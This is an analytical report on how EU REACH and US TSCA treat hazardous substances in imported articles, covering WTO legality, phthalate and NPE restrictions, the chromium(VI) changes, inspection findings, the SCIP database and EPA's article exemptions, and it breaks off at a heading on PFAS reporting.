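WTO tribunals decide whether two products are alike by comparing their physical characteristics, end uses and customs classification, and consumers' tastes and habits. Schenten and Führ compare a European article without any SVHC with a similar foreign article that contains one. The hazardous substance is a physical difference, which suggests that the two are not alike. But both have the same use, and survey data show that European consumers do not consistently prefer products free of SVHCs. They conclude that tribunals may often find such products alike, depending on the article and the substance. If a tribunal found that they were not alike, the EU would win on the first test.

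If the products are alike, the EU would not, on paper, treat the foreign one worse, since both producers would need permission to use the substance. In practice, a foreign company could not apply by itself and would have to pay for an office in Europe, an importer or an only representative. Schenten and Führ reply that this requirement has a legitimate purpose, because a European authority generally cannot serve a decision on a company abroad or punish it for ignoring one.

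The first reactions to the study raised another objection. REACH obliges European suppliers to pass information about hazardous chemicals along the supply chain, so a European applicant can draw on data that a foreign one may have to gather from scratch. The study's reply is that foreign producers can organise a similar exchange with their suppliers and pay for it with the money they save by staying out of the European system. European companies help finance that system through registration fees, a core part of ECHA's funding, so on this view foreign producers might even have the advantage.

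This reply works better for foreign industry as a whole than for a single company. A small foreign moulder may not have saved anything, because its plasticiser supplier may have kept the benefit of avoiding registration. The moulder may also buy too little to make that supplier answer its questions. But a tribunal looks at the competitive opportunities of the whole group of imports, so hardship for some producers would not by itself decide the case.

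#### Necessity and the asbestos dispute

The second test weighs the rule's objective, how much the rule contributes to it, the risks of doing nothing, and the alternatives. Protecting health and the environment is a legitimate objective, and the agreement lets each country choose its own level of protection.

Schenten and Führ rely on a dispute over asbestos when discussing the risks of doing nothing. France banned asbestos and products containing it from 1997, and Canada, a major exporter, challenged the ban at the WTO. In 2001 the WTO's Appellate Body, its highest tribunal, upheld the ban. The European side had shown that asbestos causes several forms of cancer, and nobody could establish a safe level of exposure. Because France aimed to halt the spread of this risk, a strict measure was acceptable.

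Asbestos belongs to the highest class of carcinogens, which is one of the grounds for naming a substance an SVHC. Of the 169 SVHCs identified by July 2016, 149 were carcinogenic, damaging to genes or toxic for reproduction. Schenten and Führ argue that the risks from these substances are of similarly high concern to those from asbestos, so a similarly strict rule should be lawful. An extended authorisation scheme would be milder than the French ban in one respect, since a company could gain permission by proving its case.

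The comparison has limits. The Appellate Body decided the asbestos case under the WTO's general agreement on trade in goods, and did not rule on Canada's claims under the agreement on technical barriers to trade. The evidence on asbestos was also exceptionally strong and included many deaths. By contrast, scientists can estimate a safe level for some substances toxic for reproduction, and the amount that escapes from a finished article may be far below it. However, a company in that position would have a good chance of getting permission to use the substance.

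For the remaining SVHCs, the evidence of harm is less certain. Some are very persistent and build up strongly in living things, and their long-term effects are hard to predict. For these substances, Schenten and Führ appeal to the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. Many environmental treaties contain this principle, and in a dispute over American import bans on shrimp, the Appellate Body interpreted older trade rules in light of newer environmental law. But when the EU used the principle in 1998 to defend its ban on hormone-treated beef, the Appellate Body held that it did not override the trade treaty's requirement for a risk assessment. Schenten and Führ respond that an extended scheme would include a risk assessment, because every application contains one that RAC reviews.

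An opponent could still argue that the EU would limit trade less by using its power to restrict substances in articles. Schenten and Führ reply that restriction is slower and leaves the burden of proof with the authorities, so it would not protect people as well. It also would not obviously limit trade less, since a company cannot apply for an individual exception. They regard labels and extra information duties as milder but less effective.

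The legal argument seems sound overall, although no tribunal has tested it, because the EU has never adopted the extension. The practical objections look more serious. As evidence that the scheme would work, Schenten and Führ cite inspections in 18 EEA countries that found only three breaches of the authorisation rules in 421 checks. But those inspectors visited European users of the substances. Inspectors checking imports would have to find an undeclared chemical inside a container of finished goods, and Schenten and Führ accept that enforcement agencies would need more resources.

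The number of applications could also be a problem. According to Freyr Solutions' summary, applications for chromium(VI) alone overwhelmed ECHA's committees, and the delays undermined the protection of health and the environment that authorisation was supposed to provide. Those applications came from users within Europe. Importers of articles containing Annex XIV substances could add many more, even if some applied jointly.

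### Restrictions and the burden of proof

Restrictions are listed in Annex XVII of REACH, and one that limits the concentration of a substance in products applies at any tonnage. If the limit is 0.1% and a grip contains 2%, a shop may not sell even one bicycle with that grip, whether it came from Portugal or Taiwan.

The ordinary procedure, under Article 68(1), starts when a member state, or ECHA at the Commission's request, prepares a dossier on the risk. The dossier must show that the risk is unacceptable and needs action across the EU. RAC examines the evidence of risk, SEAC examines the costs and benefits, and interested parties comment. The Commission then drafts an amendment to Annex XVII, and the member states vote on it.

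Article 68(2) lets the Commission propose a limit without a full dossier or opinions from the two committees if a substance is carcinogenic, damages genes or is toxic for reproduction, and consumers could come into contact with it. The Commission used this shortcut in 2013 for eight polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, carcinogens found in some of the oils and soot that manufacturers add to rubber. Since December 2015, rubber or plastic parts of consumer goods such as bicycles may contain no more than one milligram per kilogram of each hydrocarbon if they touch the skin for long or repeatedly. In 2018 the Commission used the shortcut again for 33 substances in clothing, textiles and footwear.

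Article 69(2) addresses the gap in authorisation by requiring ECHA to consider, once the sunset date for an Annex XIV substance has passed, whether the substance poses a risk in articles that is not adequately controlled. If so, ECHA must prepare a restriction dossier. The drafters of REACH thus expected articles to need separate treatment, and assigned the work to ECHA instead of to importers.

| | Authorisation | Restriction |
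|---|---|---|
| Who must make the case | The company, which shows that it controls the risk or that the benefits are greater | The authorities, which normally have to show an unacceptable risk |
| Imported articles | No permission needed | Covered if the rule limits what articles contain |
| Exceptions | A permit for a particular use, subject to review | Written into the rule for everyone |
| Start | The sunset date | The date in the rule; under Article 69(2), ECHA begins its assessment only after the sunset date |

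The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. If nobody knows how much of a substance leaches from a product, a company applying for authorisation has to find out or risk a refusal. In an ordinary restriction procedure, the same lack of knowledge favours the company, because the authorities cannot show that the risk is unacceptable. Imported articles make the authorities' task harder, because the people who know what the articles contain are often in another country.

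### Four phthalates

The plasticisers DEHP, DBP, BBP and DIBP are phthalates that are toxic for reproduction. The EU added the first three to Annex XIV in 2011 and the fourth in 2012, all with a sunset date of 21 February 2015. From that day, European moulders needed permission to soften PVC with any of them. Foreign moulders could still use them in goods for the European market, subject to older limits, notably one of 0.1% for three of the four in toys and childcare articles.

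Denmark had tried to close this gap in 2011 by proposing a restriction on the four phthalates in articles for indoor use and articles that touch the skin. RAC concluded in 2012 that the data did not show a current risk from people's combined exposure to the four, and the Commission did not adopt the proposal. Because the restriction procedure required Denmark to show a risk, the products stayed on sale without a finding that they were safe.

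After the sunset date, Article 69(2) required ECHA to consider the question. In April 2016 ECHA and Denmark submitted a new dossier, with newer measurements of phthalates in people's urine, and this time both committees supported a restriction. The Commission adopted it in December 2018 as Regulation (EU) 2018/2005, and it has applied since 7 July 2020. The limit, 0.1% of the plasticised material in an article, applies to the four phthalates combined, so a manufacturer cannot comply by keeping each one just below it.

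The restriction has exceptions, including electrical equipment, medical devices and food packaging, which other EU laws cover. It also exempts articles used only outdoors, provided that the soft plastic touches the skin for no more than ten minutes without a break and less than 30 minutes a day in total. A tarpaulin could qualify, but a grip that a commuter holds for half an hour a day could not. A grip containing 2% DEHP has 20 times the permitted concentration, and its importer can no longer escape the rules by bringing in less than a tonne.

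European and foreign grips now have to meet the same limit, but this took almost five and a half years from the sunset date. Throughout that time, a European moulder that gave up DEHP in February 2015 had to compete with imports that still contained it. Most of the delay arose because ECHA's duty under Article 69(2) began only after the sunset date, and ECHA then had to gather evidence and complete the full procedure.

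### Nonylphenol ethoxylates

Nonylphenol ethoxylates (NPEs) are detergents that textile mills have used to wash and dye cloth. In sewage works and rivers they break down into nonylphenol, which is toxic to fish and other aquatic life and interferes with their hormones. A 2003 EU directive banned the sale and use of NPEs for textile processing at concentrations of 0.1% or more, with exceptions for processes that did not release them into waste water. The ban took effect in January 2005 and later became an entry in Annex XVII of REACH.

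This restriction stopped EU mills from discharging the detergent but set no limit on how much could remain in cloth. Mills outside Europe continued to use NPEs, and some of the detergent stayed in the fabric. When Europeans washed their imported clothes, the residue drained from millions of washing machines into the same rivers the directive was meant to protect.

Sweden proposed a limit for the clothes themselves in 2013, and the Commission adopted one in January 2016. Since 3 February 2021, textiles that people can be expected to wash in water may not be sold if they contain 0.01% or more of NPEs by weight, measured in the whole article or in any part of it. Second-hand textiles are exempt, as are new ones made only from recycled textiles. The limit for imported clothes took effect 16 years after the limit for European mills, and five of those years were a transition period after the Commission's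 decision.

The duty to notify SVHCs could not have solved this problem. It exempts articles containing 0.1% or less of the substance, ten times the new limit for textiles. Even without that cut-off, a 200-gram shirt at the new limit contains 20 milligrams of NPEs, so an importer would need 50 million such shirts to reach one tonne. The effect on a river depends on the total from all importers, and a concentration limit reduces that total without anyone having to add it up.

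Unlike the phthalates, NPEs serve no purpose in the finished product. Mills use them as a detergent during production, and a trace remains in the shirt. A laboratory can measure that trace, so a European limit on the shirt also puts indirect pressure on mills abroad to stop using the detergent. But a mill could also pass the test by rinsing its cloth more thoroughly, which would wash the NPEs into the river beside the mill.

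The EU also added NPEs to Annex XIV, with a sunset date of 4 January 2021, a month before the limit for textiles took effect. Sweden had used the ordinary procedure and did not have to wait for the sunset date, so this case avoided most of the delay between authorisation and restriction seen with the phthalates.

### Chromium(VI) and the REACH revision in late 2026

The EU is now preparing to replace authorisation with restriction for chromium(VI). The Commission asked ECHA for a proposal in September 2023, after the large number of applications for authorisation. A six-month consultation on the proposal began on 18 June 2025, according to the consultancy Sagentia, which expected companies that use large volumes to have difficulty meeting the emission limits. EU Chemicals Platform's *Public consultation opens on a proposed EU restriction of hexavalent chromium* (2026) describes the next step,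 a consultation on SEAC's draft opinion that ran from 17 June to 17 August 2026 and covered thirteen compounds.

In December, *ECHA publishes opinion on chromium(VI) restriction proposal* (Szombathy, 2026) reported that ECHA had since sent the Commission both committees' final opinions. The restriction would allow companies to use the compounds if they kept worker exposure and environmental emissions below certain limits. RAC found too little evidence that any level of exposure is safe, and recommended stricter conditions than ECHA had proposed. SEAC considered two of the options proportionate, preferred the more ambitious one, and thought anything stricter would probably be disproportionate. The Commission will now decide in consultation with the member states.

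Eurospace supports the change from authorisation to restriction, which it expects to be more predictable, but calls RAC's limits clearly disproportionate. It would prefer to have occupational safety law govern workers' exposure. It also wants a full list of the covered substances with their standard identification numbers, because companies cannot otherwise be sure what to look for. Firms that already hold authorisations face some uncertainty too, because these will not automatically carry over, according to EcoMundo's *European Commission Outlines Transition Towards Restriction of Chromium (VI) Substances under REACH* (2025).

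The new rule would do little about imports. Its limits apply to the workplace and its surroundings, like the first rule on NPEs, so a plating shop outside the EEA would not have to meet them. Platers would still have an incentive to leave the EEA, depending on how much the European limits cost to meet. Limiting the chromium(VI) content of products has worked elsewhere. Since May 2015, leather goods that touch the skin, including imported ones, have had to contain less than three milligrams of it per kilogram. But a chrome-plated tap would pass such a test however dangerous the shop that plated it.

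A broader fix would require revising REACH itself, and no revision is expected. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's proposals, rejected the first draft in September 2025. In April 2026, Commissioner Roswall announced that no proposal would follow, and National Law Review then concluded that changes to the authorisation procedure appeared to be no longer under consideration. Extending authorisation to imported articles would need such a change, because Article 56 is in the body of the law. Restrictions are in an annex, which the Commission can amend with the approval of a committee of member states, so it can still add limits for articles one substance or group of substances at a time.

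The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background paper for a meeting of environment ministers on 25 June, gives the reasons for avoiding a full revision. The chemical industry faces high energy costs and competition from foreign companies that do not comply with EU rules, and it has asked for stability. The Commission has instead promised stronger enforcement against non-compliant imports. The paper describes a significant compliance gap for substances and articles from outside the EU, which is harder to police because foreign sellers send parcels directly to consumers. It includes a question for ministers about whether closing the gap will require new legislation.

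## What notifications and inspections have found

The compliance gap described in the Council's paper is hard to measure because customs officers cannot see the chemicals inside a finished product, and importers often do not know they are there. Most of the evidence comes from counts of company filings and from coordinated inspections, and both miss a great deal.

### Notifications to ECHA

If every company with a duty to notify under Article 7(2) did so, ECHA would have at least a rough picture of where SVHCs enter the EU in finished goods. According to Führ and colleagues, the agency had received 365 notifications covering 39 substances by 16 December 2016. The Candidate List had 169 entries that summer, so more than three quarters of the listed substances had no notifications. By 20 December 2019 the total had risen to 481, so companies across the EEA had filed an average of fewer than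 40 a year in between.

In a 2018 review that Führ and colleagues quote, the Commission admitted that it was hard to estimate how many notifications there should be, but thought the number received probably indicated low compliance. It blamed overly broad use descriptions in registration dossiers, companies' ignorance of the duty to notify, and the difficulty of getting information from suppliers outside the EU.

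The same numbers could mean that few companies have a duty to notify. In the earlier bicycle example, the duty began only above 250,000 bicycles a year. If most importers stay below the threshold or qualify for an exemption, 481 notifications might be close to the right number. We cannot tell from the count, because companies that rely on an exemption do not tell ECHA.

### The duty to tell customers

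REACH also requires companies to pass information to their customers, and this duty has no tonnage threshold. Under Article 33(1), anyone who supplies an article containing more than 0.1% of an SVHC must give business customers enough information to use the article safely, and at least the name of the substance. Under Article 33(2), the supplier must give the same information to any consumer who asks, free and within 45 days, even if the consumer hasn't bought anything. The importer of 50,000 bicycles, which had nothing to notify, still has to tell the shops it supplies about the SVHC in the grips.

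In its 2015 judgment on components, the Court of Justice held that every supplier must provide at least the substance's name, which it called a minimal requirement. Führ and colleagues conclude that a company takes a legal risk if it simply trusts its suppliers to have told it everything.

Under Article 33, however, a supplier does not have to answer if its product contains no SVHC above 0.1%, so a customer who hears nothing cannot tell whether the product has no SVHC above that level or the supplier ignored the question. Führ and colleagues report that consumers who get no answer tend to stop asking. Few people ask in the first place. The UK government's *Review of Article 33*, which examined the version Great Britain kept, noted that consumers know little about their rights under it.

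Article 33 itself does not require companies to file anything with ECHA, so counting filings cannot show whether they inform their customers. To find out, inspectors have to visit the companies and test their products.

### Inspections in 2017 and 2018

ECHA's Enforcement Forum, a network of the national authorities that enforce REACH, organised the first coordinated check of both duties. Between October 2017 and December 2018, inspectors in 15 countries visited 405 companies and examined 682 articles. ECHA's *Substances in Articles Pilot project report* (2019) explains that the inspectors concentrated on high-risk products and materials, such as soft plastics, and looked for only a few of the listed substances. Laboratory tests provided the information on an article's contents in more than three quarters of cases.

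Eighty-four of the articles, or 12%, contained an SVHC above 0.1%. Fifty-one of them contained phthalates, most commonly DEHP. Inspectors also found azodicarbonamide, a foaming agent, in yoga mats and in the lining of a hockey helmet. They then checked whether the companies had met their duties for these articles.

| Duty | Articles to which it applied | Articles in breach |
|---|---|---|
| Notify ECHA, Article 7(2) | Few | 0 |
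| Inform business customers, Article 33(1) | 45 | 40 (89%) |
| Inform consumers on request, Article 33(2) | 55 | 31 (56%) |

Some articles appear in both of the last two rows, because the company sold them to shops as well as to the public.

The inspections give some support to the view that few companies have a duty to notify. In most cases Article 7(2) did not apply, and wherever it did, the company had notified. But at least 70% of the inspected companies were small or medium-sized, which makes them less likely to import a tonne of a single substance. Inspectors also had to rely on the companies' own information, because laboratory tests can show how much DEHP a shoe contains, but not how many pairs the company imports in a year or whether someone has already registered that use.

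Companies did far worse at informing business customers, often because their own suppliers had not informed them. In 37 cases ECHA recorded whether the supplier had told the inspected company about the SVHC, and in 32 of them (86%) it had not. Many suppliers were outside the EU, where European inspectors have little power to act, and the inspectors passed only six of these cases on to another authority. When an importer does not know about a substance, every company further down the supply chain is likely to leave its customers uninformed too. National inspectors generally found importers less compliant than producers.

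Checking only the paperwork would have missed much of this, because the test results for 42 of the 84 articles did not match what the company had told the inspectors. Audits at about 200 of the companies suggest why. More than a quarter did not know about the Candidate List, and only 18% had ever heard from a supplier that an article contained an SVHC above 0.1%. Only 31 had ever rejected or downgraded a supplier for giving poor information on SVHCs.

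Large companies can do their own testing. Nike, for example, carried out almost 500,000 chemical tests in its supply chains in 2015, according to Führ and colleagues. Smaller importers mostly depend on what their suppliers tell them. Führ and colleagues also cite a survey of 174 companies in which only 47% felt well or quite well informed about SVHCs in their articles.

The 56% breach rate for consumer information is less reliable than the 89%. Consumers had asked about only five of the articles, and in four of those cases the company did not provide the information within 45 days. For most of the others nobody had asked, so strictly speaking no request had gone unanswered. The project's working group thinks national authorities probably recorded a breach when a company could not give inspectors correct information, because they assumed it would have failed a consumer too.

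None of these percentages describes the European market. Inspectors chose risky materials, which probably made the share of articles with an SVHC higher than among ordinary goods, but they tested for only a few substances, which would have lowered it. Sweden alone supplied 209 of the 682 articles. The 89% covers only articles in which inspectors found an SVHC, so it depends less on how many products contain one, but it is based on just 45 articles. Even if those 45 had been a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 95%.

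The consequences for companies were mostly mild. Authorities gave written advice in 26 cases and issued administrative orders in 14. They filed a criminal complaint or involved prosecutors in 21 cases, but imposed only two fines. A company could face more than one of these measures.

### Controls on imports in 2024

The Forum later ran a larger project, REF-12, that dealt only with imports. Inspectors in 29 countries carried out 2,603 controls during 2024, most of them in cooperation with customs. ECHA published the results in *Enforcement of compliance of imported substances, mixtures and articles* (2025).

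#### Missing registrations

Inspectors checked 1,211 substances for registration and found that 408 were exempt, for example because the company imported less than a tonne a year. Companies had failed to properly register 146 (18%) of the remaining 803, and in nearly all of these cases they had not registered the substance at all. The failure rate was 7% for substances imported on their own and 32% for substances in mixtures. These percentages imply that mixtures accounted for roughly 115 of the 146 failures.

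ECHA suggests that companies in the exporting countries do not know the EU's registration rules, and that EU importers may lack either the knowledge or the will to comply. The way the rule works may also contribute to non-compliance. Unlike a company that buys a drum of solvent, one that imports cleaning fluid and polish has to get both recipes from the manufacturers and then add up the solvent across all its products.

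The share of registrable substances that were not properly registered varied by country. It was highest for substances from Türkiye, at 48%, compared with 28% (25 of 89) for those from the United Kingdom, 16% for those from China and 7% for those from the United States. ECHA thinks Brexit could explain the British figure, because registrations held by British companies became invalid in the EU and companies had to repeat them or transfer them to a registrant in an EU country. If so, some of these substances may have complied for years and then stopped complying because of Brexit, without any change in how anyone made or used them.

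The project covered Articles 5 and 6 of REACH, which apply to substances on their own and in mixtures, but left out Article 7, which covers registration of substances in articles. The 32% therefore cannot be extended to finished goods, most of which have no registration duty. But the difference between 7% and 32% fits the idea that importers know less about a substance the more processed it is when they buy it. If so, the importer of a moulded grip probably knows even less, and any duty that depends on the importer's knowledge would be harder to enforce.

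#### Restricted substances

Restrictions do apply to articles, and REF-12 checked 1,329 products for compliance. It found that 214 (16%) broke at least one restriction. The rate was 17% for articles and 11% for mixtures, perhaps because companies understand the rules for chemical products better.

The overall failure rate depends heavily on what inspectors chose to check. Jewellery, which often contains too much nickel, cadmium or lead, made up 780 of the 1,329 products and 142 of the 214 failures. Its failure rate was 18%, compared with 7% for toys and 5% for textiles and footwear. If inspectors had checked 780 toys and 144 pieces of jewellery, instead of the other way round, and each category had failed at the same rate, the overall rate would have been about 11%.

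The available equipment may also affect the results. The share of jewellery that broke the nickel restriction rose from 8% in a 2022 project to 20% in REF-12. ECHA suspects that inspectors found more nickel because they had more screening instruments at the border. However, the same kind of instrument detects cadmium and lead, and failure rates fell from 12% to 5% for cadmium and from 11% to 4% for lead, so the rise in nickel may instead be due to differences in the samples.

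Soft plastic is harder to check, because there is no quick and reliable screening method for phthalates. Inspectors tested 136 toys for the four restricted phthalates and found too much in eight. Ten of 60 pairs of plastic shoes also failed, as did four of nine PVC bath accessories such as mats. The inspectors' questionnaire included bicycle handlebars as a category for both phthalates and polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, but the published results list none. Inspectors checked only one product for the hydrocarbons, a floor covering, and it failed.

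Inspectors get little help from customs paperwork when they check articles. An importer can use a certificate code on its customs declaration to show, for example, that REACH restrictions do not apply to a product. The existing codes were designed for substances, and inspectors had trouble interpreting them when companies used them for articles. ECHA wants the Commission to clarify the codes and create more detailed ones for articles that often break the rules.

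#### What targeted checks can show

ECHA warns that the REF-12 results do not represent the European market as a whole. Each country selected products in its own way, often using customs data to target likely offenders. Some countries also did far more checks than others, with Belgium reporting 428 and Estonia nine.

Hedlund (2026), in a presentation for the Swedish Chemicals Agency in *Forum för tillsyn*, reported that the agency's work with customs stopped more than 40,000 articles, chemical products and pesticides at the border in 2024. Nearly 70% of the electrical goods checked were illegal. That rate can't be applied to all electrical goods imported into Sweden, because authorities aim such checks at products they already suspect.

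To estimate what share of imports break the rules, inspectors would have to test a random sample of all imports for many substances. Most tests would find nothing, so an authority with a small laboratory budget has good reason to check the products where it expects to find breaches. Targeted checks also help keep illegal goods out. When REF-12 inspectors found a breach before customs had released the goods, 88% of the products never entered the market, and another 8% entered only after the importer had corrected the problem.

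### A database without a tonnage threshold

Since 5 January 2021, companies have also had to report SVHCs in articles to a database called SCIP, short for "substances of concern in articles as such or in complex objects (products)". ECHA runs the database, but the duty comes from the EU's Waste Framework Directive, as amended in 2018. One aim was to tell recyclers which products contain hazardous substances, so they could keep those substances out of recycled materials.

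SCIP applies to any article on the EU market, imported or not, that contains more than 0.1% of an SVHC. Unlike Article 7(2), it has no tonnage threshold and no exemption for uses that someone has already registered. The importer of 50,000 bicycles would have to report the grips to SCIP even though they contain only 200 kilograms of the SVHC in total.

ECHA's *SCIP duty kicks in* (2021) reports that companies submitted over five million notifications within a week of the SCIP duty's start date. A year later, the public could search seven million article notifications from nearly 7,000 companies, according to ECHA's *7 million searchable articles in SCIP database improve transparency on hazardous chemicals* (2022). German companies had submitted the most, followed by Italian and French ones.

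The figures of seven million and 481 are not directly comparable, because a single notification under Article 7(2) can cover everything a company imports with a certain substance, whereas SCIP counts articles. The number of companies is a better measure. Even if a different company had filed each of the 481 notifications, about fourteen times as many companies submitted data to SCIP in its first year.

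Thousands of companies reported to SCIP what their articles contain, which weakens the argument that companies cannot find this out. It does not prove that thousands of companies had broken Article 7(2), because SCIP also covers distributors and companies that handle only a few kilograms of an SVHC. The SCIP figures are compatible with both explanations for the low number of notifications.

The reports probably cover some industries much better than others. Industria Chimica's *Know more about hazardous chemicals in products* lists machinery, measuring instruments, electronic equipment, vehicles and rubber articles as the most common products in an early version of the database. The most common substances included lead, for example in ball bearings and batteries, but the inspectors in the 2017 and 2018 project mostly found phthalates in soft plastic.

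Part of the difference comes from which products the inspectors chose, but some may also come from which companies report. Führ and colleagues name the car industry, which has a shared database of materials, as one of the few sectors that can be reasonably confident of what its suppliers have declared. These sources mention no comparable system for sellers of cheap plastic shoes and bath mats, and SCIP may contain fewer of their products than it should.

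### The proposal to close SCIP

On 10 December 2025, the day ECHA published the REF-12 results, the Commission proposed abolishing the SCIP database as part of a package to simplify environmental law. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the Commission had concluded that the database did not effectively inform recyclers about hazardous substances and imposed significant administrative costs on companies. The Commission expects the Digital Product Passport, a planned electronic record of information about a product, to work better.

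The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the environmental simplification package* estimates that repeal would save businesses at least €225 million a year. That averages about €32,000 for each of the roughly 7,000 companies that had reported by early 2022, though that number may have changed a lot since then. This is a large expense for a small importer, and it is harder to justify if recyclers do not use the information.

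The case for keeping SCIP rests mainly on its other uses. Before the duty took effect, Führ and colleagues thought the database could give authorities an overview of SVHCs in articles that Article 7(2) could not. They also suggested that it might improve compliance with Article 33, because companies must ask their suppliers about a substance before they can report it. The finding that SCIP has not helped recyclers does not refute either point.

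The environmental law group ClientEarth objected more broadly when the Commission asked for views on simplification. It argued that the EU should not treat environmental laws as an economic burden, and put the cost of failing to implement them properly at €180 billion a year. That figure covers all EU environmental law, so it is little help in judging the value of one database.

A stronger objection is that authorities will lose information no other source supplies if the Commission closes SCIP before product passports cover the same goods. Companies would still have to inform their customers under Article 33, but ECHA would again depend on Article 7(2) to learn which companies import SVHCs in articles. The importer of 50,000 bicycles would not have to report anything to the agency.

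The European Commission cannot repeal the duty alone, because it is part of a directive that the European Parliament and the Council must agree to change. The Commission describes its proposed amendments as "limited and targeted" and considers any further changes to the directives out of scope.

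## The exemption for imported articles in US chemical law

The United States has no general equivalent of the REACH duty to notify hazardous substances in articles. Its main chemicals law, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), could in principle apply to a chemical in any form, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) exempts imported articles from most of the law's duties. Two recent rules did cover articles, but EPA has repeatedly postponed both.

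Under TSCA, manufacturing a chemical includes importing it. The eCFR's *§ 720.3 Definitions*, part of the federal regulations on new chemicals, counts a company as an importer even if the chemical arrives "as part of a mixture or article". A bicycle importer is therefore legally a manufacturer of the plasticiser in the grips, and it avoids the duties of a chemical plant only because EPA has exempted it.

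EPA's definition of an article is slightly broader than REACH's, because the object's function must depend "in whole or in part" on its shape or design, while REACH requires it to depend mainly on them. Fluids and particles are never articles by themselves.

### Three duties and their exemptions

| Duty | Quantity that triggers it | Substance in an imported article | What would lift the exemption |
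|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before making or importing a new chemical | Any amount, though low-volume exemptions exist | Exempt | A change to EPA's general rule |
| Periodic production reporting | 25,000 pounds a year at one site, or 2,500 for some chemicals | Exempt | A change to EPA's general rule |
| Notice of a significant new use | Depends on the rule for that chemical | Exempt by default | A rule for that chemical, with a finding about exposure |

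#### New chemicals

EPA keeps an inventory of chemicals that companies make or process in the United States, and any chemical not on it counts as new. A company that wants to make or import a new chemical must first send EPA a pre-manufacture notice, which the agency normally has 90 days to review. Importers do not have to send this notice if the chemical arrives as part of an article, under the rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Persons who must report*.

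Suppose a foreign manufacturer invents a plasticiser that is not on the inventory. An American factory could not normally mould grips with it until someone had sent EPA a notice. A company could import any quantity of finished grips containing it without sending a notice, so EPA might never learn that the chemical was in the country.

#### Periodic reporting

Under the Chemical Data Reporting rule, companies report every four years on the chemicals they make or import. The main threshold is 25,000 pounds (11,340 kilograms) of a substance at a single site in any calendar year since the last main reporting year, according to the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2025). This is more than eleven times the one-tonne threshold in REACH. A lower threshold of 2,500 pounds applies to chemicals that EPA has regulated in certain other ways. EPA tells importers to count all of a substance that a site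 imports or makes, except what arrives in articles.

EPA's *TSCA Chemical Data Reporting Fact Sheet* (2024) gives the example of an agent who imports brake fluid both in cars and in 50-gallon drums. The fluid in the cars is exempt, while the fluid in the drums counts towards the reporting threshold of 25,000 pounds per site. If each car held two pounds of an ingredient, an importer of 100,000 cars would bring in 200,000 pounds of it, eight times the threshold, without having to report it. A supplier that imported 25,000 pounds of it in drums to one site would have to report.

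The exemption covers only some of the chemicals in an imported car. Windscreen washer fluid counts towards the threshold because the driver sprays it out, and EPA treats the car as its container. Engine oil is exempt because it is meant to stay in the car. Like REACH's rule on registering substances in articles, the exemption depends on whether the release is intended. EPA therefore exempts dyes and water-repellent coatings on imported fabric, even though they may come off in the wash.

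#### Significant new uses

EPA can also issue a rule designating a use of a chemical as a significant new use. Companies must then notify the agency at least 90 days before starting that use, and EPA can restrict it. The agency often issues such a rule after American companies have stopped using a chemical, so that nobody can bring it back without a review. If the rule did not cover articles, the chemical could return without a review in finished goods from abroad.

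These rules exempt imported articles by default, but EPA can lift the exemption for a particular chemical, as it did in 2013 for carpets containing certain fluorinated chemicals. Congress made this harder when it amended TSCA in 2016. EPA must now find, in the rule, that a "reasonable potential for exposure" to the chemical through that type of article justifies notification. It does not have to prove that the article is harmful or that importers know what it contains.

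A July 2020 rule illustrates the effect. In 2015, EPA had proposed requiring notice for any imported article containing certain long-chain fluorinated chemicals that American manufacturers were phasing out. The final rule, issued after the amendment, covered only articles with the chemicals in a surface coating, presumably because exposure is easier to show for a coating than for a part sealed inside a machine. The test applies only to significant new use rules, so meeting it does not affect the exemptions for new chemicals or periodic reporting.

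### Reasons for exempting articles

Defenders of the exemption usually argue that importers do not know which chemicals are in their goods, that finding out would cost too much, and that people are less exposed to a chemical in a solid object than to the same chemical in a drum. The first point is often true. The law firm Pillsbury explains that manufactured parts, unlike chemicals and mixtures sold in bulk, typically come without safety data sheets or a full list of their chemicals.

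The exposure argument is the weakest of the three arguments for a general exemption. It holds for a sealed transformer but not for a coating that washes off a jacket. The 2016 test handles such differences better because EPA can consider one type of article at a time. The other two arguments are easier to check because EPA has written rules that covered imported articles and then had to deal with the affected companies.

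### PIP (3:1) and the electronics industry

Phenol, isopropylated phosphate (3:1), or PIP (3:1), is a flame retardant that also softens plastic. In January 2021, EPA issued rules on it and four other chemicals that are toxic, persist in the environment and build up in living things. The PIP (3:1) rule banned companies from processing or distributing the chemical, with some exceptions, and also covered articles containing it. For most articles, the ban was due to start on 8 March 2021.

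Companies that had never paid much attention to TSCA suddenly had to comply with it. According to EPA, the affected articles included components of mobile phones, laptops and equipment for making semiconductors. Under TSCA, distribution includes holding goods after they have entered commerce, so a company could have broken the rule by keeping laptops it already had in its warehouse.

On the day the ban was due to start, EPA announced that it would not enforce it for articles, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Proposes to Extend Key PIP (3:1) Rule Compliance Deadline* (2021). In September it formally moved the deadline to March 2022 and warned that it was unlikely to grant more time unless suppliers provided more specific information. About six weeks later, it proposed another extension in *Regulation of Persistent, Bioaccumulative, and Toxic Chemicals Under TSCA Section 6(h)* (2021).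 A final rule in March 2022 then moved the deadline to 31 October 2024, according to Keller and Heckman's *EPA Further Postpones TSCA Compliance Date for Articles Containing PIP*. The postponements extended the original two-month compliance period by more than three and a half years.

EPA explained that the companies did not appear to have checked their supply chains for PIP (3:1) before the ban. The agency had therefore not fully understood the ban's effects when it issued the rule, and had inadvertently created hardship. This supports the claim that companies do not know what is in their articles, but the exemption probably explains part of their ignorance. A phone company with no TSCA duties for its phones had little reason to ask a supplier's supplier about one flame retardant, or to follow EPA's proposals and comment on them.

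Speakers on a podcast from Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm specialising in chemical regulation, similarly thought that enforcing the original deadline would have been extremely disruptive, but also that critics were right to ask why the companies had not raised their concerns during the original comment period. One speaker, Lynn Bergeson, said that EPA should probably review whether the article exemption in most TSCA rules is still relevant.

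The case shows that two months was far too short, but it doesn't show how long companies need just to find out what their articles contain, because a ban also requires them to find a substitute, test it and redesign the part. A reporting rule requires only the information, so it should be a better test of how much the search itself costs.

### The PFAS reporting rule

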